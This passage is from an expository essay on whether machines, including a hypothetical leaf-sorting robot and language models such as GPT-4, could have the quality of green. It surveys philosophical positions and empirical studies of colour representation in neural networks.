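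Dennett applied the same idea to Shoemaker's case. A surgeon could cross signals near the start of Ann's visual pathway, and she would say that her colours had been inverted overnight. A different operation could leave those signals alone and reverse the connections between what she sees and what she remembers. She would wake up with the same complaint after either operation, and could not tell which one she had undergone. This is a strong argument against the claim that people cannot be wrong about their qualia, but a weaker argument that qualia do not exist, because a person can be wrong about the quality of yesterday's experience while still having an experience with a quality today.

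Critics of illusionism reply that an illusion of green is itself an experience, just as a straight stick in water still looks bent to the person who sees it. Frankish answers that the illusion consists of judgements and reactions, which require no special quality. He accepts that illusionists still have to explain why the brain produces such a convincing illusion.

Sacks and Wasserman described a colour-blind painter who could still say correctly that tomatoes are red, so knowing the colours of things is not the same as seeing them. An illusionist can point out that he had lost the ability to sort things by hue at a glance, and that he found food disgusting because it looked grey. Anyone who thinks he also lost a quality must explain how he could tell, since an illusionist would treat whatever he said about the loss as one more reaction and try to explain it without the quality.

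## Could a machine have the quality of green?

A hypothetical robot sorts fallen leaves, using an arm to drop green ones into one bin and brown ones into another. Its camera photographs each leaf under a lamp, with detectors behind red, green and blue filters that give three numbers for each part of the picture. A typical green leaf gives 60 for red, 95 for green and 40 for blue, and a typical brown one gives 110, 80 and 45. The program sends a leaf to the green bin if its green number is higher than its red number.

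A robot that detects a difference people see as a difference in colour might still have no experience at all, or it might have experiences whose quality is nothing like green. Different positions on where colour is located lead to different answers on both points.

### If the green is in the leaf

Nunn and Holt hold that a leaf is green before any person or robot perceives it, so they do not have to explain how green could arise in silicon. Byrne and Hilbert do not have to explain this either, because if green is a type of reflectance, a robot can respond to the same property that people see.

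A robot sorts leaves by colour only if its arm's movements depend on the leaves' surfaces and not just on the light. Suppose someone fits a reddish lamp that raises every red reading by 70%. A green leaf's red reading rises from 60 to 102, above its green reading of 95, and the arm drops the leaf into the brown bin. If the camera also photographs a white card, whose red reading has risen by the same 70%, the program can divide the leaf's red reading by 1.7 to get back to 60. The robot then keeps sorting correctly when the lamp changes.

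Holt came to think that this kind of difference mattered. In *The Freudian Wish* (1915), he described behaviour as a response that varies with some object in the surroundings and not merely with the immediate stimulus. This makes the "specific response" of his earlier essay much clearer, and the corrected robot responds in this way. Holt had used cameras to argue that illusions need no mind, so he could hardly exclude the robot for being a machine. He would have to say that the leaf's green belongs to the robot's consciousness as it does to a person's. But a thermostat also responds to the temperature of a room, and few people would accept that the warmth belongs to its consciousness, so a specific response does not seem to be enough for awareness.

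On Dretske's theory, an experience of green also needs a state whose function is to indicate green, and that function must have arisen naturally. Engineers gave the leaf-sorting robot's camera its function, so the robot fails this test.

A robot with a trained network is a harder case. A training program, rather than an engineer, produces its sorting rule by making many small changes to the network's connections to reduce its errors, so one of the network's states may exist because it indicates green. That state's function could be natural even though engineers choose what counts as an error, just as a bloodhound's nose has a natural function even though breeders choose which dogs have puppies. Dretske also required that an experience supply information to a system that can form beliefs, which excludes the leaf sorter more clearly than the origin of its parts does.

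If a machine met the conditions for awareness, naive realists such as Allen could explain simply what its experience was like. They hold that the leaf's own green makes the experience what it is, so a robot aware of that green would have the same quality in its experience as a person. No other position makes this likeness so easy to establish or so independent of what is inside the robot.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

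If the quality of green arises in the organism, a robot looking at a leaf would have to produce the quality itself. Russell held that physics does not describe what events are like in themselves, so on his view no circuit diagram could show whether an event in the robot's processor has the quality of green. Place identified experiences with brain processes, but this leaves open whether the quality depends on living tissue or on how the parts of the brain are organised.

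The Australian philosopher David Chalmers argued for organisation in "Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia" (1995). His argument starts from a person and not from a robot. Applied to a woman who is looking at a green leaf, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a silicon copy of her brain, with the same organisation down to the single neuron, would have no experience.
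2. A surgeon replaces one of her neurons with a chip that turns the same incoming signals into the same outgoing signals. Every other neuron receives what it would have received anyway, so she goes on behaving as before.
3. The surgeon repeats this until only chips are left. At every stage she says that the leaf is a vivid green.
4. By the first step, her experience has gone by the end. Either it vanished at a single replacement or it faded.
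5. If it vanished at once, one neuron among billions made the difference between a vivid green and nothing, which is hard to believe.
6. If it faded, there was a stage at which the leaf looked washed out to her while she sincerely called it vivid. She was awake, attentive and rational, yet wrong about everything she was experiencing.
7. Chalmers found this hard to believe too, and concluded that the silicon brain would have experiences after all.

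The argument so far leaves open that the copy might see the leaf as red, and Chalmers added a second argument to exclude this. Suppose the original brain sees green and the full copy sees red. If the brain is replaced with silicon a tenth at a time, the colour must differ noticeably between at least two neighbouring stages. The surgeon can build both versions of the tenth that differs between those stages and put a switch between them. Each flip of the switch then changes the leaf's colour for the woman, but she notices nothing, because the rest of her brain receives the same signals either way. Chalmers thought it very implausible that the colours someone sees could keep changing this much without the person noticing. He concluded that two systems with the same fine-grained organisation have experiences with the same quality.

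Chalmers's conclusion requires a close connection between what people experience and what they judge that they experience. But some patients with damage to the visual cortex deny that they are blind, so people can misjudge their own experience. Chalmers could answer that these patients are confused in other ways too, whereas the woman's reasoning is unimpaired. A more serious objection is that the set-up guarantees her judgements. The chips send the same signals as the neurons, so she would say "nothing has changed" whether or not anything had, and her failure to notice a change is no evidence that the colour stayed the same. The argument then rests on the assumption that a rational person could not be so badly wrong about her experience, which is plausible but not proved.

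Even if Chalmers's argument succeeds, it gives little reason to think that the leaf sorter sees green. The argument applies to a machine that copies a human brain neuron by neuron, whereas the sorter compares two numbers. The argument does not show how much of the brain's organisation a machine could lack and still see green.

The philosophers Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley proposed a machine with three layers in "Virtual Machines and Consciousness" (2003), which Kvassay (2019) discusses in *The meta-problem and the transfer of knowledge between theories of consciousness*. A reactive layer responds to what is present, a deliberative layer compares possible actions, and a reflective layer monitors the other two. The leaf sorter has only the reactive layer. In a machine with all three, the states that the reflective layer monitors might be too complex and change too quickly for the machine to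 report them fully. Sloman and Chrisley thought that such a machine would find something in itself that it could not put into words, and that some such robots would be puzzled by their own qualia.

This explains why a machine might come to talk about indescribable qualities. It does not show that a state has a quality just because it changes too quickly to report, since many states of an ordinary computer also change too quickly to report. Kvassay, a software engineer who does not think consciousness reduces to anything physical, is more cautious. He thinks such machines would have "proto-qualia", the structure and functions that lead to qualia if some irreducible form of consciousness is also present. Someone who believes, as Hartshorne did, that quality is everywhere in nature could readily accept this.

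### Whether the tissue has to be alive

The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects the idea that organisation alone is enough for experience. In "Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism" (2025), he argues that experience probably depends on being alive. A living body constantly rebuilds itself and must keep its temperature, chemistry and energy supply within narrow limits. Seth thinks brains evolved to predict and control these conditions, and that perception of the outer world grew out of this task. A program can run unchanged on many different computers, but a brain has no clear line between program and hardware, because a neuron's activity changes the neuron itself.

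Seth has also objected to the replacement argument. Some neurons seem to fire partly to clear away the waste that their own metabolism produces, so a chip that fully replaced one would need a metabolism too. A defender of Chalmers can reply that the chip need only reproduce the signals that reach other neurons. But those signals depend on the cell's energy supply and on many chemicals in the surrounding fluid, and a device that copied all of that would be close to an artificial cell. Seth's objection therefore weakens the second step as applied to ordinary chips, but it does not show that a device of another material could never replace a neuron.

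Seth's view bears more on whether a robot has any experience than on whether it has the quality of green. Being alive cannot explain the difference between green and red, since the same living person sees both. Seth has described the redness of a surface as the brain's prediction of how the surface reflects light, and a leaf-sorting machine could make such a prediction. On his view, the machine would still experience nothing, because it has no body to keep alive.

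The philosopher Ned Block asks a related question in "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" (2025). He distinguishes the roles that states play in a computation from whatever carries out those roles. In the animals most likely to be conscious, electrical impulses within neurons work together with chemical signals between them. Block thinks experience may require machinery of this kind, below the level of computation, but he does not claim to have shown that it does.

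Judging by roles and judging by biological machinery can rank the same creatures in opposite orders. A honeybee tells flowers apart by colour using electrical and chemical signals much like those in a human nervous system, but it doesn't perform most of the computations a human brain does. A future robot might perform nearly all of them without such signals. The robot is the better candidate for seeing colours if roles matter, and the bee is if the biological machinery matters. People who doubt that bees have experiences but expect advanced robots to have them are judging by roles, perhaps without noticing.

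Observing people or animals cannot settle whether the quality of green depends on the nervous system's organisation or on its tissue, because every creature known to see colours has both. Only an artificial system could have one without the other, and there would be no agreed way to tell whether it saw anything.

Integrated information theory gives a different reason for denying that the right program is enough. Hendren and colleagues identify an experience with a structure of causes and effects, and they hope to apply the theory to artificial systems, among other cases. One of them, the theory's founder Giulio Tononi, has argued in work with other researchers that an ordinary computer lacks the required structure even while it runs a perfect simulation of a brain. They hold that experience depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, and the parts of a processor affect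 one another in much the same way whatever program is running. If they are right, the replacement argument fails, since chips can copy a neuron's signals without copying its causal structure. But the theory doesn't require a system to be alive, and a machine with different circuits might have experiences.

### Colours of the robot's own

Cohen's relationalism defines colours relative to a kind of perceiver, so a robot need not share ours. The four-band example that explained metamers shows how far they could differ. Suppose the camera's red and green detectors have these weights, again invented to keep the sums short:

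- Green detector = (0, 3, 2, 0)
- Red detector = (0, 0, 2, 3)

Surfaces A and C look exactly alike to a person in even light. Surface E is new:

| Surface | Reflectance in bands 1–4 | Person's M and L responses | Camera's green and red readings | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 | 2.8, 2.3 | 1.9, 1.3 | green |
| C | 0.1, 0.55, 0, 0.6 | 2.8, 2.3 | 1.65, 1.8 | brown |
| E | 0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 2.9, 2.2 | 1.9, 1.3 | green |

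The robot separates A from C, which no person with these cones could tell apart by looking, but it cannot separate A from E, which look slightly different to the person. Someone who follows Cohen could say that A and C have the same colour for people and different colours for the robot, and that neither is mistaken. The engineer would still call it an error when the robot puts C in the brown bin, because its job is to sort leaves by the colours they have for people.

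The robot's "brown" also differs from ours in a way that better detectors would not correct. Whether a surface looks brown or orange to a person depends partly on the background. The robot applies its rule to one leaf at a time, so the background makes no difference. Its category includes most of the leaves people call brown, but it borders on different categories and applies under different conditions.

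It is less clear that these categories are colours for the robot. Cohen's definition and McGinn's account of colours as dispositions both refer to how things look to the perceiver. If nothing looks any way to the robot, no surface has a colour for it, however finely it sorts them. Relationalism therefore allows a machine to have colours of its own once it has experiences, but does not explain what would give it experiences.

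Mach began from colours as they are found in experience, and nobody has found any such colours in the robot's case. His view can at first seem more favourable to the robot because he called the green of a tree a sensation when he considered how it depends on his eye, and the robot's reading of a leaf depends on its camera in much the same way. James would add that the green must belong to a life, among memories, feelings and purposes. The robot's log of sorted leaves is a kind of history, but nothing in it matters to the robot.

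Kvassay writes that Sloman and Chrisley thought a robot that talked about its colours might apply the word "green" either to a surface that everyone can inspect or to one of its own inner states, as its own monitoring classifies them. They held that in the second use it makes no sense to ask whether two robots have the same quality, even if the robots have the same design and history. They compared this to asking whether two places are the same when one belongs to a moving train and the other to the ground.

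This seems right about the robots' private words, since neither robot can apply its own classification to the other's states. But an engineer can open both machines and find that the same circuits are active. If the quality depends on the circuits, the engineer has good reason to say the two robots' greens are alike, without using either robot's private word.

### How much structure the robot would need

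If a quality consists wholly of relations, as some hold, then a machine whose inner states were related to one another as human colours are would have the quality of green. The leaf sorter has too little structure for this. It has only two categories and a difference between them, and nothing in that pattern makes either category green, since a machine that separates coins from buttons has the same pattern.

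A better robot might have an inner state for every hue, with the states for green and turquoise closer together than those for green and purple. Newman's objection means that this closeness has to be a real relation that has effects. Paßler and Doerig require that later processes in a brain use a pattern for it to count, and the same condition applies to machines. They argue that a pattern of activity can meet this condition but wiring alone cannot. The robot would meet it if the closeness of its states for green and turquoise made it more likely to confuse the two colours, or to group them when asked.

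A structuralist may still hold that relations settle only which quality an experience has, not whether there is one. On this weaker view, a match with human colours would show that the robot sees green if it sees anything. On the stronger view, the match would also be enough for the robot to see, so it matters that researchers have already found partial matches in machines that nobody designed to see colours as people do.

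### Colour categories in networks that recognise objects

De Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, tested whether a network trained only to sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object would also divide hues into categories. They kept the network's connections fixed but replaced its last stage with a new one, which they trained to sort pictures of coloured words into a few narrow bands of the hue circle. They then showed the network hues from outside those bands and recorded which band it assigned each one to.

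They repeated this many times, each time shifting the training bands a little round the circle. If the network treated hue as a smooth scale, the borders between its answers should have moved with the bands. Most stayed nearly where they were, at about seven places. The results overlapped by 74% with a simulation of a network with fixed categories and by 48% with one whose borders moved.

Ten people did a similar task, matching a central colour to one of seven discs on a screen. The borders between their colour categories also stayed in place when the choices shifted. In both the people and the network, green was the widest category and the categories between red and yellow were narrow. A search started from random borders and kept those within which the network learned fastest. It found nearly the same borders, except between green and turquoise. When de Vries and colleagues trained the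 same kind of network on the same pictures to tell natural scenes from man-made ones, its colour divisions did not resemble the human ones.

The network had learned no colour words, so human-like categories can arise without talk about colour. But it had a good deal of indirect contact with human vision, because people had chosen the photographs and the kinds of object, and had designed the cameras for human eyes. De Vries and colleagues also found that the distribution of colours in the photographs might explain some of the borders between the categories.

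Other researchers looked for finer structure. *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2023) compared several kinds of network with colour-similarity judgements from an online survey and reported divergences between them.

Newer work suggests that the answer depends on what one compares the networks with. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, tested eleven networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. They compared the distances between these lists with a model of human colour naming, fitted to a survey of 2,496 people, in which a colour can belong partly to "red" and partly to "dark red". Since any such model will partly agree with plain colour distance, they subtracted that agreement. If *f* is the correlation of the network with the naming model, *l* its correlation with plain colour distance and *r* the correlation between those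 two references, the remaining agreement is:

(*f* – *l* × *r*) ÷ √[(1 – *l*²)(1 – *r*²)]

With invented values of *f* = 0.6, *l* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.6, this gives 0.30 ÷ 0.69, or about 0.43.

Two networks trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures did best. The better one scored 0.47 after the subtraction, against 0.28 for the best of the others. Igali and Shamoi suggest that a network must keep accurate information about colour to rebuild a picture. But they also summarise a 2025 study in which Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared sixteen networks with people's judgements of colour similarity. The closest match was CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions. A network may therefore match people on naming colours but not on judging how similar they are, or the reverse.

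For a leaf sorter, it also matters which object's colour a network records. Igali and Shamoi could read the colour of a photograph's main object from the caption-trained networks 12 to 14 percentage points more accurately than the background colour. For the networks that fill in missing parts of pictures, the difference was close to zero.

Even so, caption-trained networks can attach a colour to the wrong thing. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) tested CLIP on simple shapes in eleven colours, asking for the colour of the shape or of the background. In some conditions, CLIP named the shape's colour correctly in 73% to 92% of cases. But when the shape was black, white or grey and the background was coloured, it gave the background's colour almost every time. A person looking at a grey square on a green background would see the square as grey, so CLIP's use of "green" here does not match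 what a person would see.

### Colour words without light

A language model learns to predict the next word, or a missing one, from large amounts of text. If its training contained no pictures, it has never received light from anything, directly or through a camera. But it learned from text written by people who had seen colours.

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues studied three language models. They took the 18 colour words that American speakers used most often for a set of 330 colour samples. For each word they ran the models on 366 simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the models' internal states. They then compared the similarities among these states with those among the colours in CIELAB, a standard colour map in which distances roughly match the differences people see.

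The two orders agreed weakly, but more than chance would explain. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the best layer of one model, BERT, reached 0.24 with these sentences. When Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours, the agreement disappeared. A much simpler program, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words found near it, reached 0.23, so finding this much structure did not require an elaborate model. Writers use "violet" and "purple" near similar words, which is enough for the program to give them similar lists.

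Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, questioned later models directly. They described each of 14 colours by its hex code, six characters that specify how much red, green and blue a screen should show. For example, #228B22 is a dark green, with red at 34, green at 139 and blue at 34 out of 255. They asked the models to rate the similarity of each pair ten times. The ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4 correlated with people's at 0.89, and a map built from GPT-4's ratings was shaped like the colour wheel.

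This figure calls for caution because each prompt included three ratings by people as examples, and the models' training data might have included the published human data. GPT-4 had also learned from images. Marjieh and colleagues argue that images do not explain its success, because it improved on older models by about as much for musical pitch as for colour. They also asked it to name colours in Russian, which has separate basic words for light and dark blue. It used the word for light blue for 33 of the 330 samples and the word for dark blue for 18, whereas Russian speakers mostly used them for 26 and 29 respectively.

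The strictest comparison came from the team that also aligned the colour maps of different groups of people. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, obtained ratings from two models for every pair of the same 93 colours, again by hex code. They matched each model's map, without using the labels, to the map for people with typical colour vision:

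| Compared with the human map | Correlation | Colours matched with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| Amounts of red, green and blue | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Expected by chance | – | 1.1% |

GPT-4 matched the average person better than a standard scientific map of colour did, and far better than comparing the amounts of red, green and blue would have. Its score of 91.4% is also higher than the 51% that the same team found between groups of people. But those groups were smaller, which makes their averages noisier, so the difference does not show that GPT-4 resembles people more than they resemble one another.

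These experiments supplied hex codes as well as words. A hex code gives three numbers, much as the leaf sorter's camera does, and someone else had already done the measuring. GPT-4 had also learned from images. Abdou and colleagues' models are the clearer case of colour structure without light, but they matched human colours much less closely.

### What newer models keep of the colour map

GPT-4's ratings left open whether it had a human-like map of colour inside it. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) examines six newer but fairly small models, five of which had learned only from text. The researchers gave the models thousands of descriptions, such as "dark green" and "dull teal", in up to ten languages, and compared the internal states at every layer with CIELAB.

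On samples of 122 descriptions, the text-only models' best scores were between 0.20 and 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer, where a model predicts the next word. In three of the five models, the best score came at the start, before the model had combined any words. The best score for descriptions with a basic colour word was about four times the best score for those without one. Much of the human-like structure therefore seems to come from the vocabulary.

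Different languages matched each other more closely than any of them matched CIELAB. In the text-only models, the match between two languages averaged about 0.6 to 0.7 at the start and 0.3 to 0.6 at the end. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a geometry of colour language that is partly universal and only weakly tied to perception.

That may overstate the contrast with people. Kawakita and colleagues found that CIELAB matches people's ratings poorly in detail, so a low score against it does not show how far a model is from human judgement. The 2026 results also describe internal states, while the GPT-4 results describe answers, and the models and forms of input differed.

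It is also uncertain how much the models use the structure they have. A simple program reading the sixth layer of one text-only model could tell whether a described colour was warm or cool with 96.7% accuracy. Loyola and colleagues say that a layer's match with CIELAB predicts how well such readings work. The correlation across layers was 0.70 in one case, but only 15 of the 120 correlations they calculated were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 6. Even a perfect reading would show only that the layer contains the information. Paßler and Doerig's condition requires that the model's own later layers use the pattern, and testing this would require altering the pattern to see whether the model's answers change.

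### Why a text-trained model is a hard case

Light from a leaf affects people's eyes and brains, which affect what they write, and a language model is trained on that writing. The model's judgements about which colours are alike partly match human ones. If human-like similarity judgements were good evidence of human-like experience, there would be some reason to think the model sees green, even though green things have affected it only through words.

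Most positions can explain why a language model does not have the quality of green. On Holt's view and on Byrne and Hilbert's, seeing a leaf's green requires a response to the leaf, and the model responds to text. Seth would point out that the model is not alive, and Block that it lacks the relevant biological machinery. Chalmers's argument does not apply to the model, because it is not organised like a brain. A relationalist could say that nothing looks any way to the model in any light.

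The model poses the hardest problem for those who hold that a colour's quality consists in its relations to other colours. Like the model, a person blind from birth can learn that orange lies between red and yellow, yet nobody concludes that this person sees orange. A structuralist can answer that the blind person only knows about the relations, while in someone who sees, the relations hold among the visual states themselves. But the relations also hold among the model's own states. Its states for "violet" and "purple" are close together, and this closeness may affect what it writes.

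A better answer is that the model's colour words stand in the wrong relation to each other. They are close together because people use them in similar sentences, whereas colours are close together for a person because they look alike. The two patterns partly agree because people talk about how things look, but different relations can share a pattern, as Newman's objection showed. Structuralists who give this answer still have to explain looking alike without appealing to the quality of colour.

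Hayek's version is broader because he counted all the effects of an impulse, including those on feeling and action. A green leaf can make a person hungry, calm them or remind them of spring, and green guides where they look and what they pick. The text model has the words for these effects, and the leaf sorter performs one of the actions. A machine with a camera, a body with needs and a memory of past encounters with leaves would come much closer to having the whole pattern of effects. Hayek and his critics disagreed about whether that pattern is enough for a person to see green, and the same question applies to the machine.

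### What the measurements can show about quality

The results show that training on objects can produce colour categories like ours, and that training on text can reproduce some of the similarities people see between colours. A system that rates colours as people do therefore need not have seen them. The same reasoning weakens similarity ratings as evidence that two people share a quality of colour, although the likeness of their eyes and brains is further evidence that they do.

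At least for a structuralist, a mismatch in structure is more informative than a match. Hendren and colleagues say of comparisons between people that a match in structure is necessary for the same experience but not sufficient. If the same holds for machines, GPT-3.5's poor score would rule out a human-like experience of colours, while GPT-4's high score would leave the question open. Someone who thinks that quality depends on tissue or on the leaf would conclude nothing about quality from either score.

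Asking the machine does not help much. Suppose engineers connect the leaf sorter to a language model, so that it says "a fresh, slightly yellowish green" as it sorts a leaf. If someone asks whether it sees the green or only measures it, its answer will draw on what people have written about seeing. It would probably produce similar sentences whether or not it had any experience. An illusionist would say the same of people, since one can study the causes of their claims about qualities without assuming that the qualities exist.

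The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed reducing this difficulty by keeping everything about consciousness out of a machine's training, then seeing whether it came up with ideas about experience on its own. If the leaf sorter, trained this way, began to ask whether another robot's green was like its own, this would be better evidence than anything a present language model writes. The test would be hard to carry out for colour, because ordinary writing about leaves and paint is full of remarks on how things look. Failing the test also wouldn't rule out experience, since a bee would fail it whether or not bees see colours.
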